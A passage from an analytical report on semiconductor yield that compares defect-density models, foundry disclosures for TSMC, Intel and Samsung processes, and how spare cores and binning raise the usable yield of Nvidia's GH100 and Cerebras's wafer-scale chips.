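Tests on large numbers of chips confirm that defects cluster, but they do not give a single α. UMBC's lecture reports a test of 18,466 chips by Sematech, an industry research consortium, in the 1990s. About 76% of the chips were good, and the fitted α was 0.083, far below the range that Bogdanov and colleagues call typical. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* used burn-in results from 77,000 IBM microprocessors and found that dies which passed the wafer test but had many faulty neighbours were more likely to fail early. This is good evidence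 of clustering, but it is consistent with several of the formulas.

The industry's standard value for α has changed more than once. According to Horton, the 1997 edition of the American roadmap adopted the negative binomial with α = 2, though he preferred 5 for planning because it predicts a lower yield. By 2003 the ITRS had used 5 and then returned to 2, on the grounds that 2 better described the distribution of defects in most fabs. For GH100 at 0.1 defects per cm², changing α from 5 to 2 raises the predicted yield by about 3.5 percentage points.

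The roadmap's measurements were already getting old. Its targets for particles in 2003 were based on surveys of Sematech's members from 1997, 1999 and 2000. ITRS's *Yield Enhancement* (2007) still used survey data about six years old, and described its defect budgets as the only such data available to the public.

Systematic loss has proved harder to model. In 2002 and 2003, Leachman and C. Neil Berglund surveyed fabs belonging to five companies. Leachman's results cover 11 combinations of product and process, from the 350 nm generation to 130 nm. Random yields ranged from 52 to 99% and systematic factors from 55 to 98%. Systematic losses exceeded random losses in eight of the 11 combinations. Defect densities, fitted with the Poisson model, ranged from 0.06 to 1.44 per cm², a more than twentyfold difference between factories of the same period.

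Semiconductor Digest's *A new paradigm for evaluating IC yield loss* attributed a rise in such losses to shorter product ramps, which left engineers less time to tune the process. In 2008, *A Yield Model Incorporating Random and Systematic Yield Part I*, by Melzner of the chipmaker Infineon, described the negative binomial combined with critical area as a settled method for modelling random losses, but the modelling of systematic losses as less mature.

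Public data of this kind are hard to find for the processes that make today's accelerators. Feng and Ma applied the negative binomial to 5 nm and 7 nm chips in 2022, but they inferred their defect densities for AMD's processors from public information instead of fitting them to wafer results. Their die costs were similar to AMD's published comparison, which gives some support to the cost model as a whole but does not show which α is right.

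The largest die among Leachman's 11 cases measured 0.75 cm², less than a tenth of GH100's area. Applying these models to an accelerator therefore means extrapolating to a much larger die and across more than 20 years of process development. An α of 2 is a reasonable central value because the industry settled on it, but the evidence is too old and too varied to rule out 1 or 5.

### Why a defect density belongs to its model

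D0 sounds like something a factory could measure by counting defects. In practice, engineers often infer it by choosing a formula and solving for the density that reproduces an observed yield. For the negative binomial, Horton gives the solution as

D0 = (α/A)(Y^(−1/α) − 1)

The defect density (D0) inferred from a given yield depends on the formula. If half of all GH100 dies are perfect, the implied D0 is 0.085 per cm² with Poisson, 0.091 with Murphy, 0.102 with the negative binomial at α = 2, and 0.123 with Seeds. An analyst who puts the Seeds figure into the Poisson formula will get a yield of 37% for a die whose true yield is 50%. Putting the Poisson figure into the Seeds formula gives 59%.

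Strong clustering makes the mismatch much worse. The Sematech test gave 2.54 faults per cm² with a very low α of 0.083. The Poisson model gives the same yield on the same chips with only about 0.33 faults per cm². For a die the size of GH100, the Sematech values give a yield of 63%, while the Poisson model with 0.33 faults per cm² gives 7%.

An analyst can convert a D0 from one model to another by calculating the yield with the original formula and the area of the die that the source measured, then using that yield to solve the new formula for D0. This requires knowing the die area, the original formula and any α or layer count.

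Using one formula throughout avoids the mismatch, but extrapolating from a small die to a large one is still unreliable. If 90% of 100 mm² phone dies are perfect, all four formulas can match that result, with defect densities between 0.105 and 0.111 per cm². But they give different yields for GH100 on the same process: 42% with Poisson, 45% with Murphy, 48% with the negative binomial at α = 2, and 53% with Seeds. The phone die's yield is not enough to determine which is right.

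## What foundries disclose about defect density

Only a foundry and its customers see the wafer test results that would give an accelerator's defect density. Foundries announce some results at conferences and on investor calls, usually to show that a new process is on schedule. TSMC and Intel have occasionally given a density in defects per square centimetre. More often they show a curve without values, or give the yield of a test chip.

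| Process | Date | What the company disclosed | Die | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 2019 | 0.09 per cm² | Unspecified | Three quarters into volume production |
| TSMC N5 | August 2020 | About 0.10–0.11 per cm² | Unspecified | Early volume production |
| Intel 18A | September 2024 | Less than 0.4 per cm² | Unspecified | About a year before volume production |
| TSMC N2 | April 2025 | A curve without values | Unspecified | Two quarters before volume production |
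| TSMC A14 | July 2026 | Yield close to 90% | 256-megabit memory | About two years before volume production |
| Intel 14A | August 2026 | "Better than the target curve" | Unspecified | About two years before volume production |
| Intel 18A | November 2026 | Yield of 70% | Unspecified | About a year into volume production |

The numbers in the process names loosely refer to nanometres (N5 is a "5 nm" process) or angstroms, which are tenths of a nanometre (18A and A14).

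### TSMC

The most useful figures for AI accelerators are six years old. TSMC presented its progress on N5 in August 2020, when the first smartphone processors using that process were in production. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, read a defect density of about 0.10 to 0.11 per cm² from one of TSMC's charts, and TSMC expected a density below 0.10 in the following quarter. For N7, TSMC had reported 0.09. With α = 2, a die the size of GH100 would have a perfect-die yield of 48% at a density of 0.11 and 54% at 0.09.

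Cutress described a defect density below 0.5 per cm² as usually good, but that is a benchmark for small chips. At 0.5 per cm², 64% of 100 mm² phone dies would be defect-free, but only 11% of GH100 dies would be.

In April 2025 TSMC said that N2's defect density two quarters before mass production was lower than that of N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. TSMC's chart runs from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it, but has no values. The article also says that N2's curve starts above N5's, which fits TSMC's claim only if the two curves cross. The version of the chart printed in the article is unsuitable for measurement because its credit line names an AI image generator as the illustrator.

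TSMC's statements about N2 in 2026 were no more precise. *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) reports from that year's symposium that N2 had an improved learning curve, and that yield and defect density had kept improving even for dies over 500 mm². It gives no figures for dies of that size, which are the ones that matter for accelerators. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes N2's progress in yield as "excellent".

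On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C. C. Wei gave a yield of close to 90% for a 256-megabit SRAM made on A14, a process TSMC plans to put into volume production in 2028. SRAM is the fast memory built into processors, and foundries use blocks of it as test chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* compares this with N2, whose yield on a memory of the same capacity rose from over 50% in April 2023 to over 80% a year later.

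A process that yields 90% on a test chip can still have a very low yield on an accelerator. Suppose the test chip's memory covers 10 mm², a plausible size chosen for illustration. With α = 2, a 90% yield then implies about 1.1 defects per cm², and at that density only 3% of GH100-sized dies would be free of defects. Such a defect density would be acceptable two years before production.

### Intel and Samsung

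In September 2024, Intel said that 18A, now its newest process in production, had a defect density below 0.4 per cm². HotHardware's *Intel's Alleged 18A Chip Manufacturing Struggles* later used this figure to challenge a Reuters report of poor yields. It calculated that about 64% of 115 mm² dies would work, which matches the result from Murphy's formula. That is the estimated size of the largest die in Panther Lake, a processor for personal computers. For a die the size of GH100, the same density gives a yield from 4% with the Poisson formula to 23% with Seeds.

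Intel's later statements fit the Reuters report better. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025, has since acknowledged that 18A's yield was poor when he arrived. That autumn, Intel announced that 18A had reached its lowest defect density yet (Zuhair, *Intel’s ‘Highly-Anticipated’ 18A Node Achieves Record-Low Defect Density*), as you would expect from any process that is still improving. *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress, but still lags behind*, an article Chen posted to an industry forum, describes the yields at about that time as usable but too low for a fast ramp, and not expected to reach the industry standard until 2027.

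One possible explanation is that defect density leaves out some losses. A die fails functionally if a circuit is broken, and parametrically if its circuits all work but run too slowly or use too much power. A die that fails parametrically may contain no defect. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, acknowledged that adjusting 18A for performance had hurt its yield, but 3DTested points out that he did not say which kind of failure was responsible.

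In November 2026 Tan put 18A's yield at 70%, according to Shilov's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (2026). *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that Tan did not specify whether he meant functional yield, parametric yield or the share of dies fit for sale. Two months earlier, *英特尔或克服制造难题 18A工艺良品率已达80%* (吕, 2026) had relayed a report of about 80% for Panther Lake in the second quarter. The higher figure could be wrong, or the two could measure different things.

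If the 70% is for a 115 mm² die and reflects only losses from scattered defects, it implies 0.31 to 0.37 defects per cm², depending on the formula. That is barely below the limit Intel gave two years earlier, before volume production began. Intel's defect density may have fallen only slightly, but it seems more likely that the 70% includes losses that the earlier figure left out.

For 14A, Intel's next process, Zinsner disclosed only that defect density was ahead of the company's target and falling faster than on any process since 22 nm, more than a decade ago. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* questions the comparison with 22 nm because a similar rate of improvement does not mean a similar density, and because better inspection equipment may have changed what Intel counts as a defect.

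The available yield figure for Samsung's 2 nm process comes from press reports. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) mentions a reported yield in the mid-50s percent but doesn't name the die. If 55% of dies were perfect, defect density would be about 0.70 per cm² for 100 mm² phone dies and about 0.09 per cm² for dies as large as GH100. The process could therefore be poor or excellent, though later coverage suggests it is poor. In August, *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) still described yield as a problem. In December, *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) did the same, while reporting that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung as a manufacturer.

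### Yield learning

Defect density normally falls as a foundry gains experience with a process. Engineers call this yield learning. They trace failed dies to a machine, material or step, correct the cause and check the next wafers. More wafers give them more failures to study. In its 2025 slide, TSMC also credited the variety of products on a process, because varied designs help engineers find and correct problems sooner.

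TSMC plans to start N2 production in five fab phases, or sections of a factory site, within the first year. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* suggests this could speed up learning, because each phase generates its own defect data and TSMC can copy a successful fix to the others.

Simplifying the process can also lower defect density, because each step is a chance to ruin a die. Cutress thought that N5 did better than N7 partly because it used more extreme ultraviolet light, which can replace four older printing steps with one.

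A yield figure therefore needs a date. For example, a process's defect density might fall over four quarters from 0.20 to 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10 per cm², while output rises from 1,000 wafers a quarter to 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. With α = 2, the yield of a GH100-sized die would rise from 30% to 51%. The average over all 10,000 wafers would be 44%, so applying the final quarter's yield to the whole year would overstate the number of perfect dies by about 14%.

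The date of a defect density figure can be ambiguous. According to 3DTested, a wafer takes around 120 days to pass through a modern fab, and fabs track defect density from when wafers enter the line. On that basis, a figure for January describes wafers that come out around May, and applying it to wafers that come out in January would overstate their yield.

Yield does not improve steadily on every process. Intel announced in late 2025 that 18A's yield was rising by 7% a month, which it presented as normal for the industry. But 3DTested reports that yields on earlier Intel processes had improved erratically and sometimes fallen.

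The 7% monthly improvement could mean compound growth or seven percentage points. If it is compound growth and Intel kept it up for the year before Tan announced 70%, the yield at the start of that year was about 31%. If it is percentage points, the same calculation gives a starting yield below zero, so Intel cannot have kept up that pace all year. Projecting a yield from such a rate requires knowing which meaning applies and when the improvement will level off.

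Yield can also vary between wafers, so a figure from a few good wafers can be far above the average. In July 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) covered a report that Intel had solved this problem in its 18A process.

### The 4 nm and 3 nm processes behind Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia's Blackwell uses a 4 nm process, and its successor, Rubin, uses a 3 nm one. TSMC's disclosures since 2020 do not include a defect density for either process, so analysts have to estimate it from related ones.

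The case for a low defect density is stronger at 4 nm. N4 is an enhanced version of N5, and according to TSMC's annual report it entered its fourth year of volume production in 2025. N5's defect density was already near 0.10 per cm² in 2020, so after five more years of learning on the same process family, 0.05 to 0.10 is a reasonable assumption. With α = 2, that gives a Blackwell-sized die a perfect-die yield of roughly 50 to 70%. Even 50% could be too optimistic if the 2020 figure came from small dies or left out systematic losses.

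Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024), in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*, describe Blackwell as the first generation of Nvidia's data-centre processors to stay on the previous generation's process, which they attribute to problems with TSMC's original 3 nm process. Nvidia had to use twice as much silicon, but TSMC already had years of practice with the process from making Hopper.

There is less evidence for 3 nm. The base process, N3, was in its fourth year of volume production in 2025, and an improved version, N3P, was in its second. TSMC plotted the two as a single curve in its 2025 comparison, so N3P probably benefits from what engineers learned on N3. But N5 had the steepest early improvement on that chart, so 3 nm may not have reached 0.10 defects per cm² as quickly as N5 did. At 0.15 defects per cm², a GH100-sized die would have a perfect-die yield of 39%.

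### From a disclosed density to an accelerator

Even an exact, current defect density may not apply to a die near the reticle limit, partly because the test chip has a different layout. Tom's Hardware cautions that a high SRAM yield shows low defect density and good uniformity on a highly repetitive structure, but does not directly represent the yield of a commercial processor. An accelerator also contains irregular logic, long wires and circuits for communicating with other chips, which can fail in ways that a block of memory would not reveal.

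Memory designers usually add spare rows and columns that can replace faulty ones. If a foundry counts repaired memories as good, a defect density calculated from their yield will be too low, because it leaves out the defects in the replaced rows and columns. TSMC did not say on the July call whether its 90% figure was from before or after repair.

The same problem arises when somebody infers a defect density from the yield of a product with spare cores. Suppose 50% of GH100-sized dies are perfect and 80% are good enough to sell. With α = 2, the 50% yield implies 0.10 defects per cm², while the 80% yield implies only 0.03. Starting from 0.03 and then raising the yield to account for harvesting would count the harvested dies twice.

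Foundries also choose which figures to publish. TSMC gave values for N5 when they compared well with N7's, and Intel cited a favourable comparison for 14A without the underlying numbers. Chang and Chao report that TSMC announced a yield above 98% for its largest CoWoS packages at its Taiwan symposium in May 2026. These claims are probably accurate, since customers can check them against their own wafers. But companies have little reason to publish bad results, so the public figures are likely to favour successful processes and times when results were good.

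Foundries' customers could disclose yields themselves, but they rarely do because the figures would reveal their costs to competitors. Nvidia was an exception in 2024, when it commented on Blackwell's yield, but it did not give a percentage.

### The Blackwell mask change

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024. In early August, the technology news site The Information reported a design flaw in the chip (Fortune, 2024). Wccftech describes a rumour at the time that the fault lay in TSMC's CoWoS packaging. The suspicion was natural because Blackwell was the first major product to use the new CoWoS-L version.

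Nvidia confirmed a yield problem when it published its quarterly results on 28 August. Finance chief Colette Kress said Nvidia had "executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield" (The Next Platform, 2024). She expected production to ramp up in the fourth quarter, which ran from late October 2024 to late January 2025, and bring in several billion dollars of revenue. On the call with analysts, chief executive Jensen Huang said no functional changes were necessary, according to Quartz.

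Customers had received working samples in the previous quarter, which is consistent with a design flaw. A chip can work as designed and still be hard to manufacture. If its layout leaves too little margin for ordinary variation in production, some copies will work and others will fail. Nvidia could pick working copies to send to customers, while a full production run would have exposed how many had failed.

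Huang was blunter in October. "It was functional, but the design flaw caused the yield to be low," he told reporters, as quoted from Reuters in HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*. He took full responsibility on Nvidia's behalf and dismissed reports of tension with TSMC as "fake news". TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Clarifies No Tension with TSMC* (2024) reports that he credited TSMC with helping to fix the problem and resume manufacturing "at an incredible pace".

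Public accounts of the Blackwell flaw don't explain the engineering in detail. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* links it to the processor die and reports that TSMC found it late, which forced Nvidia to rework the design before mass production. Epoch AI describes it as a packaging problem. Both accounts could be right, because the masks for a die also define the contacts that connect it to its package. A badly placed contact could cause failures during assembly, and a new mask for the die could prevent them. Whether the loss counts towards die yield or packaging yield depends on which test caught it.

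This loss came from Blackwell's design, so defect density could not have predicted it. A Blackwell die is about as large as GH100, and TSMC makes both on the same family of processes, so any of the yield formulas would give them nearly the same yield, about 50% at 0.10 defects per cm² and α = 2.

A flaw like this lowers the systematic factor, Ys, in the formula Y = Ys × Yr. If it had ruined half of the otherwise perfect dies (an invented figure), Blackwell's perfect-die yield would have been about 25%. An outsider who knew that yield and attributed it to scattered defects would have inferred a defect density of about 0.24 per cm². Using that density would have halved the estimate for Hopper, which did not have the flaw.

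The recovery would have been just as hard to model, because yield learning lowers defect density gradually, while a corrected mask can raise the yield in one step, and only for wafers printed with it. An estimate of early Blackwell output should therefore treat wafers made with the old and new masks separately, even if TSMC's defect density was the same for both.

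## How disabling faulty cores raises yield

At 0.1 defects per cm², roughly the density TSMC reported for N5 in 2020, the Poisson formula gives GH100 a perfect-die yield of 44%. But Nvidia does not need perfect dies. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* lists 144 cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, on a complete GH100 and 132 on the H100 in its SXM5 server format. Nvidia can therefore disable several faulty cores on a die and still sell it as the same product.

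### Finding and disabling the bad cores

Manufacturers can disable faulty cores because the cores on a chip are identical and each can work without the others. Wafer testing identifies the faulty cores, and the manufacturer fuses them off. The chip then numbers the remaining cores consecutively, so they appear to software as cores 0 to 131 with no gaps. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this process "floorsweeping".

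Nvidia disables cores in pairs, so a faulty core's neighbour is disabled too, and GH100's 12 spare cores amount to six spare pairs. Many of the disabled cores still work, because Nvidia disables six pairs even on a die with only one faulty pair, so that every H100 of this type has the same number of cores.

Nvidia seems to be flexible about where the 132 active cores lie on the die. A strict rule would make some spare cores useless. *DGNA* (2026), a study that mapped Nvidia chips by timing their memory accesses, found 66 active cores on each side of an H100. Fan and colleagues show an H200, an accelerator made from the same die, with 68 on one side and so 64 on the other.

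### Other spares, and parts without any

GH100 also has spare memory circuits. According to Mujtaba, the full die has 60 MB of shared cache and 12 memory controllers, while the H100 uses 50 MB and 10. In *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the H100 has five memory partitions on each side, each with its own slices of cache, while the H20, another Hopper accelerator, has six. An H100 can presumably tolerate one defective partition on each side.

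Whether a die has spare cache slices depends on the product. Fan and colleagues list 60 MB of cache for the H200, which is all the cache on the die, so a die with a bad cache slice can become an H100 but not an H200.

Links between dies can have spares too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures*, note that two industry standards for such links, AIB and UCIe, provide extra bumps or lanes at very little cost. But a spare helps little if the same defect destroys it. *YAP+* (2025) simulated hybrid bonding, which joins the metal pads of two dies directly, and gave each pad a duplicate. Yield improved substantially only when the pad and its duplicate were more than 400 µm apart, far enough for one to escape the defect.

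A graphics processor typically has only one block that distributes work among the cores and only one connection to the host computer, so a die that loses either is scrap. A defect inside a core can also damage circuits outside it, for example by shorting a shared power line.

### The yield when m of n cores must work

Suppose a product needs at least *m* of the *n* identical cores on its die. Each core has area *a*. The rest of the die has area *U*, and for now any defect there is fatal. If defects fall independently, the probability that a given core works is

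y = e^(−aD0)

The probability that one particular set of *k* cores fails and all the others work is (1 − y)^k y^(n−k). There are n!/(k!(n−k)!) ways to choose the set, a number usually written C(n,k). Multiplying the two gives the probability of exactly *k* faulty cores. The product tolerates any number from zero to n − m, and it also needs the rest of the die to be free of defects, so the yield is

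Y = e^(−UD0) × Σ C(n,k) (1 − y)^k y^(n−k), summed from k = 0 to k = n − m

*Theseus* (2024), a study of wafer-sized chips, uses the same sum for the cores but counts the working ones instead of the faulty ones.

Two special cases help check the formula. If the product needs every core, the sum reduces to yⁿ and the formula becomes the ordinary Poisson yield of the whole die. If there are always enough spares, the sum is 1 and the yield is e^(−UD0), which depends only on the area outside the cores.

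### GH100 with twelve spare cores

If cores occupy 60% of GH100's 8.14 cm² die, they take up 4.88 cm², or about 3.4 mm² per core, leaving 3.26 cm² for everything else.

At 0.1 defects per cm², a die has an average of 0.49 defects in its cores. About 61% of dies have no faulty cores, 30% have one, 7% have two and a little over 1% have three or more. The probability that a die has more than 12 faulty cores is about one in a hundred trillion. Nvidia counts cores in pairs, and the probability that a die needs more than the six spare pairs is still about one in a million.

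The sum is therefore effectively 1, and the yield is e^(−0.326), or 72%. On a wafer with 67 GH100 dies, about 48 are good enough to sell, including about 30 that are perfect. At 0.2 defects per cm², the yield is 52%, compared with 20% if Nvidia needed all 144 cores to work.

Defect densities from 0.05 to 0.2 give yields from 85% down to 52%, close to the 50 to 85% that Epoch AI considers typical of advanced processes. This match only weakly supports the 60% share of cores, because a different share with slightly different densities would fit just as well.

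### How much of the die is cores

The 60% share of the die taken up by cores is an assumption, and it affects the yield substantially. At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield is 67% if cores take up 50% of the die and 78% if they take up 70%.

Nvidia does not publish the share. Buyers of TechInsights' floorplan study, *NVIDIA Hopper H100 Tensor Core GPU TSMC Custom NVIDIA 4N FinFET Process*, probably have better information. Public breakdowns of commercial processors are scarce, so researchers without access to such studies measure photographs of bare dies, as *DICE* (2026) does for an older Nvidia chip.

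The best public check comes from the A100's die, GA100, which preceded GH100 and is nearly the same size. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) models GA100's area using annotated die photographs, and its total is within about 5% of the real area. In the model, halving both the cores and the shared cache shrinks the die by 42.1%, so together they make up about 84% of it. Increasing the cache from 10 to 40 MB adds 9.6% to the modelled die's area. At that rate, GA100's 48 MB take up about 14% of the die, leaving 70% for the cores.

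The 70% figure is slightly high because it includes wiring between cores and other area that is otherwise unexplained, which the model spreads evenly over the cores at 0.46 mm² each. For 128 cores, this area totals 59 mm², or 7% of the die. Without it, the cores' share is about 63%.

Other sources allow a lower figure. *Accelerator Codesign as Non-Linear Optimization* (2017) measured a photograph of the GTX 980, a much older graphics chip, and attributed 102.65 of its 398 mm² to input and output, memory controllers and other overhead. That leaves at most 74% for the cores and shared cache together. *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), an article by Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized AI chips, estimates that caches, controllers and on-chip wiring occupy "perhaps up to 50%" of a die. So 60% is a sensible central value for GH100, and 50 to 70% is a plausible range.

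A bigger weakness of the calculation may be its assumption that the other 40% of the die has no spares. If cache and memory circuits make up half of that 40%, and an H100 can lose one of the six partitions on each side, the yield at 0.1 defects per cm² would be about 85% instead of 72%. The 20% of the die given to these circuits is also an assumption, but a reasonable one, since GA100's cache and memory interfaces take up about a quarter of the die in the 2023 model. The estimate remains 72% for the H200, which needs all the cache.

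### Why a few spares are enough

The table shows GH100's yield with different numbers of spare cores, assuming that cores take up 60% of the die's area, defects are independent and Nvidia can disable cores one at a time.

| Spare cores | 0.05 defects per cm² | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.2 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 1 | 83% | 66% | 39% |
| 2 | 85% | 71% | 48% |
| 3 | 85% | 72% | 51% |
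| 4 | 85% | 72% | 52% |
| 12 | 85% | 72% | 52% |

At 0.1 defects per cm², the first spare core raises yield by 22 percentage points and the second by five. All the spares after the third together add about a tenth of a point, because by then almost every failed die fails from a defect outside the cores, which spare cores can't fix.

This holds even at a high defect density. At 0.5 defects per cm², six spare pairs would still be enough for about 99% of dies, but the yield would be only 20% because most dies would have at least one defect in the other 40% of their area.

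It also limits what a manufacturer can gain by selling heavily cut-down versions. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* found that a GA100 with half its cores and half its cache would keep about 95% of its performance on average when running a language model, and suggested salvaging faulty dies for that purpose. The idea makes sense for performance, but if the formula is right, hardly any dies have too many bad cores for an ordinary product, so nearly all the extra chips would come from tolerating bad cache.

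### Less sensitivity to defect density

Doubling the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2 per cm² cuts GH100's yield by more than half without spare cores (from 44% to 20%), but by only a little over a quarter with them (from 72% to 52%). With enough spare cores, an 814 mm² die has the same yield as a 326 mm² die without spares.

Disabling faulty cores makes production easier to estimate. Public figures for defect density are old, vague or both, but an analyst whose figure is wrong by a factor of two will make a much smaller error in the number of sellable dies than in the number of perfect ones.

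Inferring defect density from yield has the same problem. If 80% of GH100 dies are sellable and only 326 mm² of each die is vulnerable to defects, the implied density is about 0.07 defects per cm². A modest error in the reported yield, or in the 60% share of the die assumed to tolerate defects, changes the inferred density substantially.

### What clustering changes

The binomial formula assumes that one faulty core says nothing about the next. If the density varies from die to die, a die with one faulty core is more likely to have others. The remedy is the same as for perfect dies: average the yield, now including the sum over faulty cores, over the distribution of densities. When spares are plentiful and the distribution is a gamma distribution, the average is

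Y = (1 + UD0/α)^(−α)

This is the negative binomial formula with the unspared area in place of the whole die. For GH100 at 0.1 defects per cm² and α = 2, it gives a yield of 74%, compared with 51% for perfect dies. Clustering makes the later spares slightly more useful relative to the first. The first spare core adds about 22 percentage points with independent defects and about 18 with α = 2, while the other 11 together add about six in both cases.

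The choice of yield model matters much less when a die has spares. At 0.1 defects per cm², the four formulas give yields of 44 to 55% for defect-free GH100 dies. When applied only to the part of the die without spares, they give yields of 72 to 75%.

Liu and colleagues calculate each core's yield with the negative binomial formula and then treat core failures as independent. For cores as small as GH100's, this shortcut is almost the same as assuming no clustering. With α = 2, it gives a 61% chance that all 144 cores work, the same as the Poisson formula, whereas applying α = 2 to the cores' total area gives 65%.

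Defect clusters smaller than a die are harder to handle, because they can damage several neighbouring cores at once. Varshney and Meindl warn in *Yield Modeling with Redundancy* that clustering can substantially affect the yield of circuits with spares. Fan and colleagues located the active cores on 28 H200s, and their results provide some evidence that clustering matters for GH100. The die has eight groups of 18 cores. On 23 of the accelerators, Nvidia had disabled one pair of cores in each of six groups, which looks like a deliberate attempt to spread the losses evenly. But four others had lost at least three pairs from a single group, including one that had lost four.

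If Nvidia spreads the losses whenever it can, most of the pairs missing from those groups were probably unusable. Independent defects at 0.1 per cm² would put three faulty pairs in one group on about one die in 5,000, compared with one in seven in the sample. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the sample is small and some of the dies may have come from the same wafers. The pattern could be due to clustered defects, a fault in circuits that several pairs share, or cores that worked but were too slow. Any of these would give Nvidia a reason to keep six spare pairs when the formula suggests two or three would be enough.

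### Cerebras and the wafer-sized chip

Cerebras applies the same principle to a chip made from nearly a whole wafer. Its WSE-3 measures 46,225 mm², about 57 times the area of GH100. Cerebras gives a defect density of about 0.001 per mm² (0.1 per cm²) for TSMC's 5 nm process. At that density, each chip has about 46 defects on average, and the chance of a chip having none is about one in a hundred quintillion.

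Cerebras' WSE-3 has 970,000 cores of about 0.05 mm² each and is sold with 900,000 active. That leaves about 1,500 spares for each expected defect. The company needs so many because a spare has to be near the core it replaces, and the wiring has to route data around the fault. Its first wafer-sized chip had about 1 to 1.5% extra cores, according to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*. The newer WSE-3 Turbo has the same area and number of active cores as the WSE-3, according to Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*.

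In *Cerebras WSE-3*, Lal independently simulates how the wafer's spare cores might work. The simulated wafer has 84 regions, each with 68 columns of 170 cores, and 12 rows in every region are spare. The spares take up about 6.5% of the wafer. With the default settings, the wiring can bridge one dead core but not two adjacent ones in the same column, and the wafer is scrapped if any region can't be repaired. At 0.1 defects per cm², two adjacent dead cores in a column would appear on only about one wafer in 500.

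That result depends on Lal's assumption that defects are independent. One particle or scratch that disabled two adjacent cores would scrap the wafer under these rules, so the real chip probably has more flexible routing. Cerebras acknowledges that a cluster of defects could overwhelm the spares and disable a chip.

A very large chip needs backups for almost all of its area to yield well. If just 1% of Cerebras's wafer-sized WSE-3 had no backup, that 1% would measure 4.6 cm², and the yield at 0.1 defects per cm² could not exceed 63%. Cerebras therefore needs spare wiring as well as spare cores.

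Cerebras's comparison with Nvidia is less convincing. Cerebras calculates that a wafer of H100-sized dies loses 164 times as much silicon to defects as a WSE-3. It assumes 72 dies per wafer, though only 67 fit on a regular grid, and gets its figure of 6.2 mm² per core by dividing the area of the entire die by the 132 active cores. More importantly, a defect wastes no additional silicon if it falls in a core that Nvidia would have disabled anyway. The two chips use almost the same share of their cores, 93% for the WSE-3 and 92% for the H100.

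### What spares cost

Spare cores take up silicon whether or not the die needs them. Liu and colleagues account for this extra area in their model of chips assembled from chiplets, small dies that share a package. The model places random faults in cores and in the routers that connect them, finds the largest connected set of working cores, and counts the chiplet as good if that set is large enough. Repeating this many times gives the yield.

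For a chiplet with 12 working cores, two spares gave the lowest total cost for the finished chip. With six, each chiplet cost more to make than one with no spares, because yield was already so high that the extra area outweighed the gain. Six was still best over the chip's lifetime, since spares left over from manufacturing can replace cores that wear out. A manufacturer may therefore have good reason to include more spares than yield alone would justify.

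Routers need spares as well, because a failed router can cut off a working core. Using both spare cores and spare routers reduced the lifetime cost per unit of computing to 1.12 on the model's arbitrary scale, compared with 1.88 for spare cores alone. Splitting a design into more chiplets made the spares less effective, because a spare on one chiplet cannot replace a faulty core on another.

These results are for a hypothetical 14 nm design. Liu and colleagues compared their manufacturing cost estimates with those from Feng and Ma's model and found an average difference of 4.7%, but agreement with another model is weaker evidence than agreement with factory data would be.

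### Sorting by speed and power

A die with 132 working cores can still fail to qualify as an H100. Tiny differences in manufacturing make the transistors on some dies slower than on others, or cause them to leak more current. Raising the voltage can speed up a slow die but also increases its power use. Manufacturers therefore measure speed and power during testing and sort the dies into grades, a process called binning.

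A die that misses the limits for one product may meet those for another. Mujtaba lists a peak clock speed of about 1,850 MHz and a power limit of 700 W for the SXM version of the H100, compared with about 1,650 MHz and 350 W for the PCIe card version. A die too slow for the SXM version may therefore be fast enough for the PCIe card. Die yield counts any die that can be sold as some product, so it falls only when a die fails the limits for every product, not when a die is downgraded.

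Sorting and covering defects both use up spare cores. If a die has two faulty pairs, Nvidia can use the other four spares to disable its slowest or leakiest cores. SemiAccurate described this trade-off for the GTX 480, a 2010 graphics card that Nvidia had planned with 512 shaders, which are small processing units, but sold with 480. SemiAccurate argued that a chip with fewer shaders could perform better because of this sorting, known as binning.

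An estimate can account for the loss from sorting by multiplying the yield by the share of otherwise good dies that pass. If 5% of otherwise good GH100 dies failed the limits for every product, the yield would fall from 72% to about 69%. The 5% is hypothetical, and the real share depends on both TSMC's process and where Nvidia sets its limits. For example, Nvidia could sell more of the same dies by lowering the advertised clock speed.

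## What the specifications of shipped chips show about harvesting and China variants

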